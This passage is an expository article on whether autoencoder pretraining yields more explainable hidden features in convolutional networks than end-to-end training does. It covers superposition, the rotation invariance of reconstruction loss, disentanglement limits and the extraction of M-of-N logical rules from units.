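# Autoencoder pretraining and the explainability of a convolutional network's hidden features

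## What is a hidden feature, and what counts as explaining one?

A convolutional neural network classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers, each of which does a simple calculation on the output of the layer below. The network learns the numbers used in those calculations from examples. Its hidden features are the many intermediate quantities it computes between the image and the answer, and people who want to know why a network gave some answer usually ask what those features are. A network can learn its features and its classifier together from labelled images. It can also learn the features first without labels, as an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input), and have a classifier added afterwards. Whether the autoencoder's features are easier to explain depends a good deal on what one accepts as an explanation.

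### A small network that reads digits

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) used a network small enough to describe step by step. Its input is a 28×28-pixel greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

The first convolutional layer has 16 units. Each unit is a 3×3 grid of weights that slides over the whole image. At every position the unit multiplies the nine pixels under the grid by its nine weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through an activation function $g$, so that its output is

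$$g\Big(\sum_j w_j x_j + b\Big).$$

One common choice of $g$ is the rectified linear function, ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Another is tanh, which maps every sum to a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose the left column of weights is −1, the middle column 0, the right column +1 and the bias −1. On a patch that is black on the left and white on the right, the sum is 3 − 1 = 2, and the unit is active. On a patch of a single shade, the sum is −1, which ReLU changes to 0. The hidden feature this unit responds to is the left edge of a white stroke.

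The unit produces one number for each pixel, 28 × 28 = 784 in total, which together map where in the image its pattern occurs. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, describes these as 784 neurons with identical weights. Since they all respond to the same pattern, the whole channel counts as one unit.

Max pooling then shrinks each map by keeping the largest number in each block. With 2×2 blocks, the usual size, a 28×28 map becomes 14×14. The second convolutional layer has 8 units, and each takes input from a 3×3 window across all 16 maps, which makes 144 inputs. After another round of pooling, 392 numbers remain. They go into a fully connected layer of 128 units, each with its own weight for every input and a linear activation function. The final softmax layer has one unit per digit. It forms a weighted sum $z_k$ of the 128 values for each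 digit $k$ and turns the ten sums into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

The values computed between the pixels and the ten probabilities are called hidden because neither the images nor the labels fix them. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) explains that a network without hidden layers has no internal representation and is limited to the coding that the outside world provides, so it cannot compute some simple functions. For example, a single layer of threshold units cannot compute "one or the other but not both". In the first convolutional layer, drawing a unit's nine weights as a picture often shows what the unit responds to. This stops working in later layers, because a unit's inputs there are the outputs of other units.

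### What training fixes and what it leaves open

End-to-end training adjusts all the weights together. It starts from random values, runs labelled images through the network and measures how far the output is from the correct labels. Call this error $E$. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, $w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\partial E/\partial w$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The derivatives come from backpropagation, which computes an error signal $\delta$ for the last layer and works downwards from there:

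$$\delta^{\,l-1} = g'(z^{\,l-1}) \odot (W^{\,l})^{\top}\delta^{\,l}.$$

Here $W^{\,l}$ holds the weights of layer $l$, $z^{\,l-1}$ holds the weighted sums in the layer below, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training adjusts a hidden unit's weights only according to their effect, through all the layers above, on the error in the predicted label, and no term measures whether a person could make sense of the unit.

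The labelled task depends little on individual units, as Zhou, Bau and colleagues showed in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). They took a version of the image classifier AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and replaced the 256 units of its last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those units. This is a rotation $Q$ of the vector of activations, and it loses no information, since the next layer can undo it by applying $Q^{\top}$. But the number of distinct human concepts that matched an individual unit fell by 80%. In a related network, trained on a set with more scene categories, they froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones, once on the original units and once on the mixtures. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the mixtures.

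So one has to measure explainability separately from classification accuracy. The same result is also encouraging, because training produced units that match concepts far more often than random mixtures of units do, even though the error has no term that favors such matches.

### Why many people doubt that single units can be explained

The simplest way to store knowledge in a network is to have one unit for each thing. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation and complained that many people simply assumed it was the best way to use parallel hardware. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. The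 best-known candidate, a human neuron that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends* (*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026).

Artificial networks show the same thing. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) gives the example of units that respond both to cats and to the fronts of cars. People often mix up the terms for this, so the definitions in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) are useful. A unit is *polysemantic* if it seems to represent several unrelated concepts. A concept has a *distributed representation* if it corresponds to a combination of units rather than a single one. A layer is in *superposition* if it represents more concepts than it has units. Superposition makes polysemantic units and distributed representations hard to avoid because, as *In Search of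 Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out, a layer with fewer units than independent concepts cannot give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others. The second convolutional layer of the digit network has eight units, and handwriting surely has more than eight kinds of stroke, so that layer may be in superposition.

Spreading concepts out may also have advantages. Odense mentions that similar concepts can then lie close together, so an unfamiliar input lands near familiar ones. Odense also mentions that errors build up gradually as the network stores more, whereas a local scheme might fail all at once.

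*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) uses this to argue against looking for meaning in single units. If every unit takes part in representing everything, changing one weight shifts what all the units contribute. Adding one training image, or just running the training again, would change what a given unit responds to, so any meaning read into that unit is an accident of the training run. The paper notes that Hinton himself conceded that units "may have no particular meaning as individuals".

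This argument depends on the premise that the representation is fully distributed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* allows for concepts spread over two to five units as well as over a whole layer, and the rotation experiment would have come out differently if single units were no better than random mixtures. The point about retraining is harder to dismiss. However, when Zhou and colleagues trained the same network three more times from different random starts, they found roughly the same number of concept-matching units each time. So it may be an accident which unit does what, but the number of explainable units looks more like a property of the training set-up, and the number is what matters when comparing two ways of training.

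Explaining networks with logical rules has attracted particular suspicion. Odense cites Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton among those who consider rule extraction inadequate for deep networks. He replies that a symbolic description of a network nearly always exists, to any desired precision. The open question, he says, is whether that description is short enough to read, which can be measured.

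### What would count as an explanation

Researchers who set out to explain a network do quite different things, and they don't all answer the same question.

One way to explain a unit is to find a short rule that predicts when it is active. Odense does this for a unit in a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as the digits. The unit takes a 5×5 patch as input, and he counts it as active when its output is at least 0.134. The rule has six conditions, each requiring a certain pixel to be above (or not above) a threshold, and it predicts "active" when at least three of them hold. On one test patch, four conditions held and the unit's output was 0.474, so the prediction was right. Over 1,000 patches, the rule was wrong 6.1% of the time. A rule with a single condition was wrong 33% of the time.

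The conditions in a rule refer to the layer directly below, which consists of pixels for a first-layer unit and other units for a higher one. A rule for a higher unit can therefore be short and correct without telling the reader what the unit responds to in the image. Odense concedes that shortness is only a rough guide to whether people will understand a rule, since that depends on who they are and what they need it for.

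A hidden feature can also be explained by naming a human concept that it matches. Zhou and colleagues compare the parts of images where a unit is most active with areas that people have labelled as, say, a dog or a wheel. If the overlap is large enough, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. This method depends on which concepts people have labelled. It can't identify a unit that responds to the corner of a room if nobody has labelled corners of rooms, and it also misses anything that a group of units represents jointly. Labels for objects, textures and colours are of little use for explaining features of handwritten digits.

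Attribution maps show how much each part of one image contributed to one output. LIME, a popular method of this kind, divides the image into segments and makes many copies, each with a random set of segments filled with an average shade. It runs the copies through the network and fits a linear model to find which segments mattered most, without needing access to the network's internals.

A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a unit is active whenever three of six scattered pixels are bright, that rule describes it perfectly, but it matches no concept we have a name for. Deep in a large network, a unit may match "dog" fairly well even though no short list of conditions on the layer below predicts it. An attribution map can highlight the dog's ear even if the network's units fail both tests. A claim that one kind of training gives more explainable features could therefore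 be true by one standard and false by another.

Attribution maps also usually explain a decision, while rules and concept labels for hidden units explain features. Rules can explain decisions too. For example, a rule for the softmax layer might predict the label "7" when at least three of five listed hidden units are above their thresholds. This explains the decision in terms of features but doesn't explain the features. Odense thinks it is often sensible to stop there with rules. He argues that describing a circle in terms of pixels would be hopeless, but that it becomes very simple for someone who already has the notion of a semi-circle.

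One could know what every hidden unit responds to without knowing which units mattered for a particular image. To find those units, Zhou and colleagues multiply each unit's activation by the weight the classifier gives it and rank the units by the result. For a photograph the classifier had labelled "gardening", the top units were detectors for person, arm, plate and potted plant.

### Faithful to the network or right about the image

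Classification accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which an explanation agrees with the network. If the network mistakes a 7 for a 1, and a rule extracted from it also gives 1, the rule is faithful even though the label is wrong. Papers do not always label the two measures distinctly. Odense and d'Avila Garcez, for example, report the fidelity of their rules in columns headed "Acc.", so 99% in those columns does not show how accurately the network classifies digits.

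Fidelity matters because a faithful explanation can reveal errors that testing misses. Odense retells a case in which a model learned from hospital records to predict which patients would survive. It rated one especially deadly combination of symptoms as safe for discharge, because patients with those symptoms had gone straight to emergency care and mostly lived. The predictions fitted the records, so testing the model on more of the same records would not have revealed the problem. A faithful explanation would have revealed it, while one that gave sensible medical reasons the model did not use would have hidden it.

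Concept labels need the same check. In the rotation experiment by Zhou and colleagues, some of the random mixtures looked like clean head detectors when judged only by the images that activated them most, but their overlap with heads across the whole data set was poorer than those images suggested.

### The question as an experiment

To test whether autoencoder pretraining gives more explainable features, one would train two copies of the same architecture on the same images, one end-to-end and the other first as an autoencoder, and apply the same measure to the hidden units of both. One would also record how well each copy classifies, since easily explained features have little value if they are useless for the task.

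Differences in architecture, training data or normalization could be mistaken for an effect of pretraining. Zhou and colleagues counted more distinct concept detectors in deeper architectures than in AlexNet, and more in networks trained on scenes than in networks trained on objects. Batch normalization, a common step that rescales the activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%.

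Odense and d'Avila Garcez came close to the experiment just described. They trained three copies of the digit network: one end-to-end with ReLU, one end-to-end with tanh, and one with ReLU whose first three layers were trained as an autoencoder before the softmax layer was added. The two ReLU networks differ only in their training, so comparing them tests the effect of pretraining. If the autoencoder's features are easier to explain by this standard, its units should need shorter rules than the other ReLU network's units at the same fidelity.

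## How does autoencoder pretraining produce features?

An autoencoder learns from images alone. It has two parts: an encoder, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $h$, the code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into a picture $\hat{x}$. For a network with one hidden layer, Larochelle, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring Strategies for Training Deep Neural Networks*, write the two parts as

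$$h = f(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = g(W^{*}h + c).$$

Here $W$ and $W^{*}$ hold the weights, $b$ and $c$ the biases, and $f$ and $g$ are activation functions. Training lowers the reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, added up over the pixels:

$$C = \sum_k (\hat{x}_k - x_k)^2.$$

Autoencoder pretraining uses the same gradient descent and backpropagation as end-to-end training, but it trains the network's output to match the input instead of a label. The entries of $h$ are the hidden features.

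The encoder in a convolutional autoencoder is a convolutional layer. *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances* (Paine, Khorrami and colleagues, 2014) reuses the encoder's filters in the decoder. Each number in the code adds a copy of its unit's filter, scaled by that number, to the reconstruction at the position the number came from. A first-layer unit's weights therefore show both the pattern it responds to and the pattern it adds to the reconstruction.

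### Stacking the layers

Greedy layer-wise pretraining builds a deep network out of such small autoencoders. "Greedy" means that each layer does its own job as well as possible without regard to the layers that come later. For a network with the shape of the digit network, the steps would be:

1. Give the first convolutional layer, with its 16 units, a temporary decoder, and train the pair to reconstruct the image.
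2. Fix the first layer's weights and run every training image through it. The 16 maps that come out (14×14 after pooling) are now the data. Train the second layer's 8 units, again with a temporary decoder, to reconstruct those maps.
3. Fix the second layer, and train the 128 fully connected units to reconstruct its 392 outputs.
4. Discard the decoders and put a softmax layer with random weights on top.

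One can then freeze the pretrained layers and train only the softmax layer on labelled images, which leaves the hidden features exactly as reconstruction training produced them. Alternatively, one can fine-tune the whole network with ordinary end-to-end training on the labels, starting from the pretrained weights.

Fine-tuned features reflect both pretraining and fine-tuning. Larochelle and colleagues argue that they stay fairly close to the pretrained features because fine-tuning stops early and can't move the weights very far, but their character can still change. In *Reviving autoencoder pretraining*, Xie and Thuerey (2022) measured how much information each layer of a small six-layer network shared with the input and with the correct output. After classical pretraining, the early layers held a lot of information about the input, and the last layer was poorly matched to the output. Fine-tuning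 then shifted the information towards the output. To test whether reconstruction produces explainable features, it is therefore better to examine frozen features, or at least to measure features both before and after fine-tuning.

Another option is to train the whole stack jointly as one autoencoder. With $E_1, E_2, E_3$ for the three encoding layers and $D_1, D_2, D_3$ for their decoders, joint training minimises a single error,

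$$\lVert x - D_1(D_2(D_3(E_3(E_2(E_1(x)))))) \rVert^2,$$

and adjusts all six at once. Layer-wise training minimises three separate errors, one per layer, and only the first of them concerns pixels. Paine and colleagues do something in between: they add one layer at a time and keep the earlier ones fixed, but always measure the error on the original image.

The choice between layer-wise and joint training affects the features. In layer-wise training, the second layer has to reproduce the first layer's output, including detail that hardly matters for the image. In joint training, the first layer can adapt to the third, but no separate error trains the intermediate layers to be good codes by themselves. Two networks described as "pretrained as an autoencoder" can therefore have learned their middle layers in quite different ways.

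### How to stop the network from copying

An autoencoder can have a low reconstruction error without having learned anything useful. Before pooling, the first layer of the digit network turns a 784-pixel image into 16 × 784 = 12,544 numbers, which is more than enough to hold a copy of the image. Suppose one unit has a weight of 1 in the centre of its 3×3 grid, zeros elsewhere and a bias of zero. Its map is then an exact copy of the image, and the decoder can output that copy with zero error even if the other fifteen units contribute nothing.

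Larochelle and colleagues describe a less obvious way for an autoencoder to copy its input when it uses sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Very small encoder weights keep the outputs near the middle of that range, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line, and large decoder weights scale the signal back up. The researchers prevented this by making the decoder use the encoder's weights, so the two sets of weights could not differ in size.

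The oldest remedy is a bottleneck, a code with fewer numbers than the input. A network that encodes 784 pixels in 128 numbers has to exploit regularities, such as the fact that a pixel in the middle of a stroke usually has bright neighbours.

Adding noise to the input discourages copying even when the code is large. A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged image $\tilde{x}$, perhaps with some pixels blacked out, and its error is measured against the clean image $x$. Copying the input would reproduce the damage, so to lower the error the network must infer the missing pixels from those around them.

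A sparsity penalty allows many units but lets each one be active only rarely. Charte, Charte and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis on the use of autoencoders for representation learning*, give one form of it,

$$\sum_j (\rho - \rho_j)^2,$$

where $\rho_j$ is the average activation of unit $j$ over the data and $\rho$ is a low target. Training adds this to the reconstruction error.

Max pooling is another safeguard against copying in convolutional networks. Paine and colleagues modeled their autoencoder on the 2011 convolutional autoencoder of Masci and colleagues, which relied on max pooling and the flat ends of the tanh function, with no further penalty. With 2×2 pooling, the copying unit keeps only the brightest of every four pixels, and the decoder has to fill in the other three. A filter shaped like part of a stroke does better because a single pooled value can then account for a whole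 patch. The 16 pooled maps still hold 3,136 numbers, four times as many as the image has pixels, so pooling here restricts the form of the code more than its size.

Paine and colleagues used ReLU units and fixed all biases at zero, which also discourages trivial solutions. Their first layer learned oriented edges, in colour and in brightness, and spots with a contrasting surround, all of which people can recognise at a glance. Larochelle and colleagues trained a fully connected autoencoder on handwritten digits and got a more mixed result. Many units responded to a small area of the image, but some had fine-grained patterns of weights spread across the whole image.

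### Why the method arose and why most people stopped using it

In the mid-2000s, researchers could not train deep networks reliably. Hinton wrote in *Learning multiple layers of representation* (2007) that backpropagation needed labelled data and did not work well in deep networks. When training started from random weights, networks with three or more hidden layers usually performed worse than networks with one.

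The breakthrough came in 2006, when Hinton, Osindero and Teh, in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, trained a network one layer at a time without labels, using restricted Boltzmann machines, which are small probabilistic models of the data. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2006) applied the method to autoencoders in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*. Larochelle and colleagues then tested it at length on digits, where it cut the classification error of a three-layer network from 2.40% to 1.41%.

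Their explanation is that pretraining starts the labelled training near a good solution and also restricts which solutions fine-tuning can reach, which helps on new images. They also tried training the layers one by one on the labels, but this helped less. They thought this was because a layer trained to be immediately useful for the labels throws away aspects of the input that later layers could have used. This also matters for explainability, because it means the two kinds of training keep different information.

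In 2014, Paine and colleagues wrote that pretraining had fallen out of favour for four reasons: ReLU units, which pass error signals down through many layers better than sigmoids do; data augmentation, which makes extra training images by shifting or flipping existing ones; dropout, which switches off random units during training; and large labelled data sets. In their own tests, pretraining helped when unlabelled images far outnumbered labelled ones and slightly hurt performance when the numbers were equal. Xie and Thuerey add that the layer-wise method itself has a weakness, because the bottom layers finish training first and can't be corrected if a higher layer requires different features.

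Xie and Thuerey's own method keeps the idea of reconstruction but drops the separate phases for each layer. Their network runs forwards as usual, with $d_{m+1} = M_m d_m + b_m$ for layer $m$ (leaving out the activation function). It then runs backwards through the same weights,

$$d'_m = M_m^{\top}(d'_{m+1} - b_m),$$

and training adds the penalty $\sum_m \lambda_m \lVert d_m - d'_m \rVert^2$ to the error on the labelled task, where $\lambda_m$ sets the weight of layer $m$. Every layer should therefore be recoverable from the one above, and all layers learn together. The penalty applies only during pretraining, and ordinary fine-tuning follows. Since the labels take part from the start, this is a different thing from learning features without labels, and results for it can't simply be carried over to classical autoencoders.

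### Reconstruction since 2021

Learning by reconstruction came back on a large scale with He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. A masked autoencoder cuts the image into patches and hides about 75% of them at random. The encoder processes only the visible patches, and a small decoder fills in the rest. If $x_1$ is the visible part and $x_2$ the hidden part, the error is essentially

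$$\lVert g(f(x_1)) - x_2 \rVert^2,$$

with the pixel values in $x_2$ rescaled first, as *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) sets out. This is a denoising autoencoder in which the damage consists of missing patches. After training, users throw away the decoder and either freeze the encoder or fine-tune it, just as in 2006.

*Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes masked autoencoders as a widely used reference point but notes that more powerful methods, such as DINO and JEPA, have appeared. Those methods predict the output of another network rather than reconstructing the image's pixels. Reconstruction is still used as a first stage, for instance in the industrial image and video models of *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) and in *FLORO* (2026), a model for ecological remote sensing.

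In *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) again argued for training on pixels, using Pixio, an enlarged masked autoencoder trained on two billion web images. With its encoder frozen, Pixio estimated depth in photographs of rooms better than DINOv3. The copying problem had returned in a new form, because a network can often fill a hidden patch plausibly by continuing the visible patches next to it. They therefore hid blocks of 4×4 patches, since 8×8 blocks made the hidden content unpredictable.

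They also report that the most useful features of the original masked autoencoder appear before the end of the encoder, as early as block 20 in an encoder with 32 blocks of layers. They suspect that the decoder was too small, so the last encoder blocks did part of the pixel reconstruction. A deeper decoder improved the features considerably, which is consistent with that guess but doesn't prove it. Comparisons of explainability might therefore give different results depending on which layer is chosen.

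Nearly all of this work uses vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches that exchange information, rather than convolutional networks. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) is an exception, as its experiments include a convolutional autoencoder with about 850,000 parameters. The autoencoder receives the image with the hidden pixels set to zero, plus an extra channel that marks their positions. The paper then tests the frozen encoder with a simple classifier on top. This test shows whether the features contain the information the classifier needs, but not whether any single unit is explainable.

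### Why reconstruction might give explainable features

The hopeful argument is that an autoencoder might learn the few causes that produce an image. For a handwritten digit, these are which digit the writer meant, how thick the pen was, and how much the writing slants. A short code with one number for each cause would take far less space than the pixels and would be enough to redraw the digit fairly well. So a network that must reconstruct images from a limited code might end up with units for thickness and slant. People call such a code disentangled. Larochelle and colleagues wrote that a good representation should disentangle the factors that explain the data, and named this as one aim of training each layer without labels. Charte and colleagues make a similar claim for autoencoders with suitable penalties, and give the example of a network for faces with one feature for hair colour and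 another for nose size.

Xie and Thuerey point out that a classifier trained on labels can ignore shape if colour is enough to tell the classes apart, whereas a network that must reconstruct its input has to retain information about both.

Xie and Thuerey tested this on a toy problem. Each image had a bright peak in either the top left or the bottom right, along with random scribbles, and the network had a single fully connected layer. They extracted the main input patterns from the trained weights and measured how closely these resembled the training images, with lower scores being better. Their method scored 0.217, classical autoencoder pretraining 0.319 and standard training 0.500. Classical pretraining did better than standard training, but its scores varied widely (±0.114), and the peaks were visible only with the reverse pass. The problem was also about as easy as one could design,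 since there were only two patterns to find.

Reconstruction error is summed over pixels, so a busy background contributes far more to it than the small detail that distinguishes two classes. The network may therefore devote many units to texture that people don't need explained. A more basic problem is that reconstruction doesn't require an autoencoder to put thickness in one unit and slant in another, even if it has captured exactly the right information.

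### Why the loss does not favour meaningful units

This is easiest to see when the network is linear, with no biases or activation functions. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, write its reconstruction error over a data set $X$ as

$$\mathcal{L}(W_1, W_2) = \lVert X - W_2 W_1 X \rVert^2,$$

where $W_1$ is the encoder and $W_2$ the decoder. Now take any rotation $Q$ of the code. Replace the encoder by $QW_1$ and the decoder by $W_2Q^{\top}$. Since $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity,

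$$(W_2 Q^{\top})(Q W_1)X = W_2 W_1 X.$$

Every reconstruction is the same as before, and so is the error.

Say that the code has two units, that the first gives the thickness of the stroke and the second its slant, and that some image has the code (3, 1). Rotate the code by 45 degrees, so that the new units are

$$h'_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h'_2 = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The image now has the code (2.83, −1.41). Neither unit represents thickness or slant any more, but the decoder can recover both by undoing the rotation. An autoencoder that minimises reconstruction error is just as likely to learn the second code as the first, or any of the infinitely many others.

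What a linear autoencoder does learn is the right subspace. Its code retains the directions in which the data vary most, the so-called principal components, but in some arbitrary mixture. Kunin and colleagues show that the freedom is even greater than rotation, because any invertible matrix $G$ works if the decoder applies $G^{-1}$. The usual penalty on the size of the weights narrows the freedom to rotations and reflections, which leave the sum of squared weights unchanged. To go further, one has to treat the units unequally. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) does it with a penalty of a different strength for each unit, and then each unit learns one component. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) shows that the extra term in a variational autoencoder has the same effect in the linear case. (A variational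 autoencoder encodes each image as a probability distribution and pulls these distributions towards a fixed simple one.)

A principal component is the direction of greatest remaining variation, which may well be a blend of thickness and slant, so it need not mean anything to a person.

Rotation also limits what Xie and Thuerey's toy test can show. They compared the images with the columns of $V$, the right singular vectors of the weight matrix $M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. Rotating the units by $Q$ gives $QM = (QU)\Sigma V^{\top}$, which has the same $V$. Their score would therefore be the same whether each unit held one peak or every unit held a mixture of both. It shows that the layer as a whole contains recognisable patterns, but not whether single units do.

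The next layer of a classifier can also undo a rotation, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, and the digit network could learn such a rotation in its 128 fully connected units because they are linear. So the argument doesn't favour training on labels, though it removes one reason to expect the autoencoder to do better.

### Could a cleverer method find the true factors?

The problem extends beyond linear networks and squared error, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They assume that independent factors $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_d)$, with $d > 1$, generate the data. They then show that infinitely many functions $f$ mix the factors completely, so that changing any one entry of $z$ changes every entry of $f(z)$, while $f(z)$ has exactly the same probability distribution as $z$.

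Suppose some method, given only images, finds a code that matches $z$ perfectly, with one unit per factor. A world whose true factors were $\hat{z} = f(z)$ would produce images with the same distribution, so the method would find the same code there. In that world the code would be completely entangled, because a change in a single true factor would change every unit. No method that uses only the images can therefore match the true factors in both worlds. For factors with a bell-shaped distribution, $f$ can be a rotation, but the theorem also covers distributions that rotation changes, such as a uniform one.

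The theorem does not rule out a method that works on real images. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that the theorem does not account for the structure real data may have, and that some networks may naturally learn $z$ rather than $f(z)$. They would do so because their built-in assumptions happen to suit the data, not because reconstruction requires it.

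Locatello and colleagues tested such assumptions in practice by training more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, using six methods designed to produce disentangled codes. The random starting weights and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models turned out well, but there seemed to be no way to identify them without labels. All six methods were variations on the variational autoencoder with a code of ten numbers, so the study doesn't directly test a plain convolutional autoencoder. But if methods designed to separate the factors are this unreliable, it would be surprising if a plain autoencoder did so reliably.

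Disentanglement is also a stricter requirement than being describable by a short rule, because a unit that mixes thickness and slant is not disentangled, but a short rule may still describe it.

### What nonlinearity and sparsity change

Activation functions restrict rotation. The rotated code in the example contained the value −1.41, which no ReLU unit can output, so an encoder that ends in ReLU units can't produce that code. One can generally still reorder ReLU units or rescale them by positive factors, but those changes don't alter what a unit responds to. Max pooling also restricts mixing, because the largest value of a mixture generally differs from the same mixture of the largest values. The convolutional layers of the digit network are therefore less free to mix their units than the linear layer above them.

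The restriction can be weak, though. If a unit's bias is so large that its sum stays above zero for every training image, ReLU changes nothing and the unit is effectively linear. Sigmoid units with small weights are nearly linear too. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022) shows that a nonlinearity may accomplish little by itself. Under ordinary gradient descent, a sigmoid autoencoder learned only a mixture of the principal components. Its units learned the individual components only after a change to the training updates broke the symmetry between them. Even then, the leading component in that data was a sinusoidal wave, which is not a concept people would normally use to describe a picture.

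Sparsity more directly favors representing each feature with a single unit. Suppose an image has the code (3, 0), so only the first unit is active. After the 45-degree rotation, the code is (2.12, −2.12). The sum of the squares is 9 in both cases, so a penalty on squares doesn't change, but the sum of the absolute values rises from 3 to 4.24. A penalty on absolute values therefore favors the code with one active unit. This helps with features that are absent from most images, such as the closed loop at the top of a 9. It helps much less with thickness or slant, which every digit has to some degree, because a unit for either would be active nearly all the time.

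## How can the explainability of a feature be measured with logical rules?

Odense and d'Avila Garcez measure how explainable a unit is by searching for a logical rule that uses the unit's inputs to predict whether the unit is active. They score the rule on how often it is wrong and how long it is.

### Turning activations into true-or-false statements

Logical rules work with statements that are either true or false, but a unit's activation is a number. The method therefore gives each unit a threshold and replaces the number with a statement such as "the activation is at least 0.134". Logicians call such a statement, or its negation, a literal.

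The obvious threshold is the average activation. Odense rejects it because many units have very skewed activations, so that being above average may say little about the unit's effect on the rest of the network. He uses information gain instead, a quantity familiar from decision trees. It starts from the entropy of a set of labels,

$$S = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of examples with label $k$. The entropy is 0 if all the labels agree and 1 bit if two labels are equally common. A threshold $a$ divides the examples $X$ into a set $X^+$, where the activation is at least $a$, and a set $X^-$, where it is lower. The information gain is the drop in average entropy:

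$$S(X) - \frac{|X^+|}{|X|}S(X^+) - \frac{|X^-|}{|X|}S(X^-).$$

The unit to be explained gets the threshold with the largest information gain about the network's own predictions, which serve as labels. This threshold defines a literal $H$. Each input to the unit then gets the threshold with the largest information gain about $H$.

Odense gives a small example with a unit that computes $h = x_2 - x_1$ and three inputs $(x_1, x_2)$: (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (0.5, −1). The unit's values are 0.5, 0 and −1.5, and the network's outputs are 1, 1 and 0, which have an entropy of 0.92 bits. A threshold at 0 on $h$ separates the two 1s from the 0, which gives an information gain of the full 0.92 bits, so $H$ is "$h \geq 0$". For $x_1$, a threshold at 1 separates the second example from the other two, which differ in $H$, and the average entropy falls to 0.67 bits. A threshold at 0.5 leaves all three examples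 on the same side, so the method picks the threshold at 1. Because $x_1$ has a negative weight, its literal is the negation, "$x_1$ is below 1".

For a convolutional unit, the method finds the best threshold at each position in the image and keeps only the position with the highest gain, which yields one rule per unit instead of 784. The rule describes the unit only at that position. Typical pixel values vary across the image, so thresholds that suit the middle may work badly near a corner that is almost always black.

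The gain can be tiny. For the Fashion-MNIST unit with the threshold of 0.134, the best position gained 0.05 bits, whereas ten equally common classes have an entropy of 3.32 bits. Such a small gain is unsurprising for a first-layer unit that covers a 5×5 patch, but it means the threshold depends on a weak signal, and another sample of images might have given a different threshold.

Odense also concedes that his method fixes all the thresholds beforehand, although the best threshold for an input may depend on the rule that uses it. The baselines in *Learning Predictive Checklists with Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2024) include one method that sets every threshold at the mean and another that tries to avoid this problem by learning the thresholds together with the rule.

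The thresholds also differ from rule to rule. A unit might have a threshold of 0.5 in the rule that explains it and 0.7 in a rule for the next layer, so one can't chain the two rules. Odense describes ways to make the thresholds consistent but didn't use them, because errors in one layer's rules would carry over into the next. His rules always take their inputs from the network itself, so the scores describe each layer separately. Good scores therefore don't explain how the whole network gets from pixels to an answer.

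### Rules that need only some of their conditions

Suppose a unit has six on-or-off inputs, each with a weight of 1, and is active when at least three are on. A rule that requires all six inputs to be on covers only one of the 42 combinations that activate the unit. Adding a separate rule for each of the others would produce a lookup table, whereas the single rule "at least 3 of these 6" describes the unit exactly.

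This is an M-of-N rule, here 3-of-6. It means "or" when M = 1 and "and" when M = N. *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists* (2021) points out that checklists have the same form, and that early machine learning work used such rules to explain the predictions of neural networks. M-of-N rules suit networks because each rule is itself a very simple unit that adds up its true literals and compares the total with M.

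The drawback of this simplicity is that every literal counts equally. For example, a unit with weights 2, 1 and 1 that is active when the weighted sum reaches 2 will be active if the first input is on or if both of the others are. No M-of-N rule is right for all eight input combinations, and the best ones are wrong on one of them, an error of 12.5%. Some rule error can therefore remain however long the rule is.

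### Cutting the search down

Building an M-of-N rule for a unit with $n$ inputs requires choosing which inputs to include and a value for M. The sign of each weight determines whether its literal is negated, so there are $n \cdot 2^{n-1}$ possible rules. That is about 419 million for 25 inputs and about $2 \times 10^{40}$ for the 128 inputs of a softmax unit in the digit network.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez sort the literals by the absolute size of their weights, largest first, and consider only rules made from the first N literals in that order. A rule with four literals must use the inputs with the four largest weights. For each N from 1 to $n$ they test every M from 1 to N, which makes

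$$1 + 2 + \cdots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

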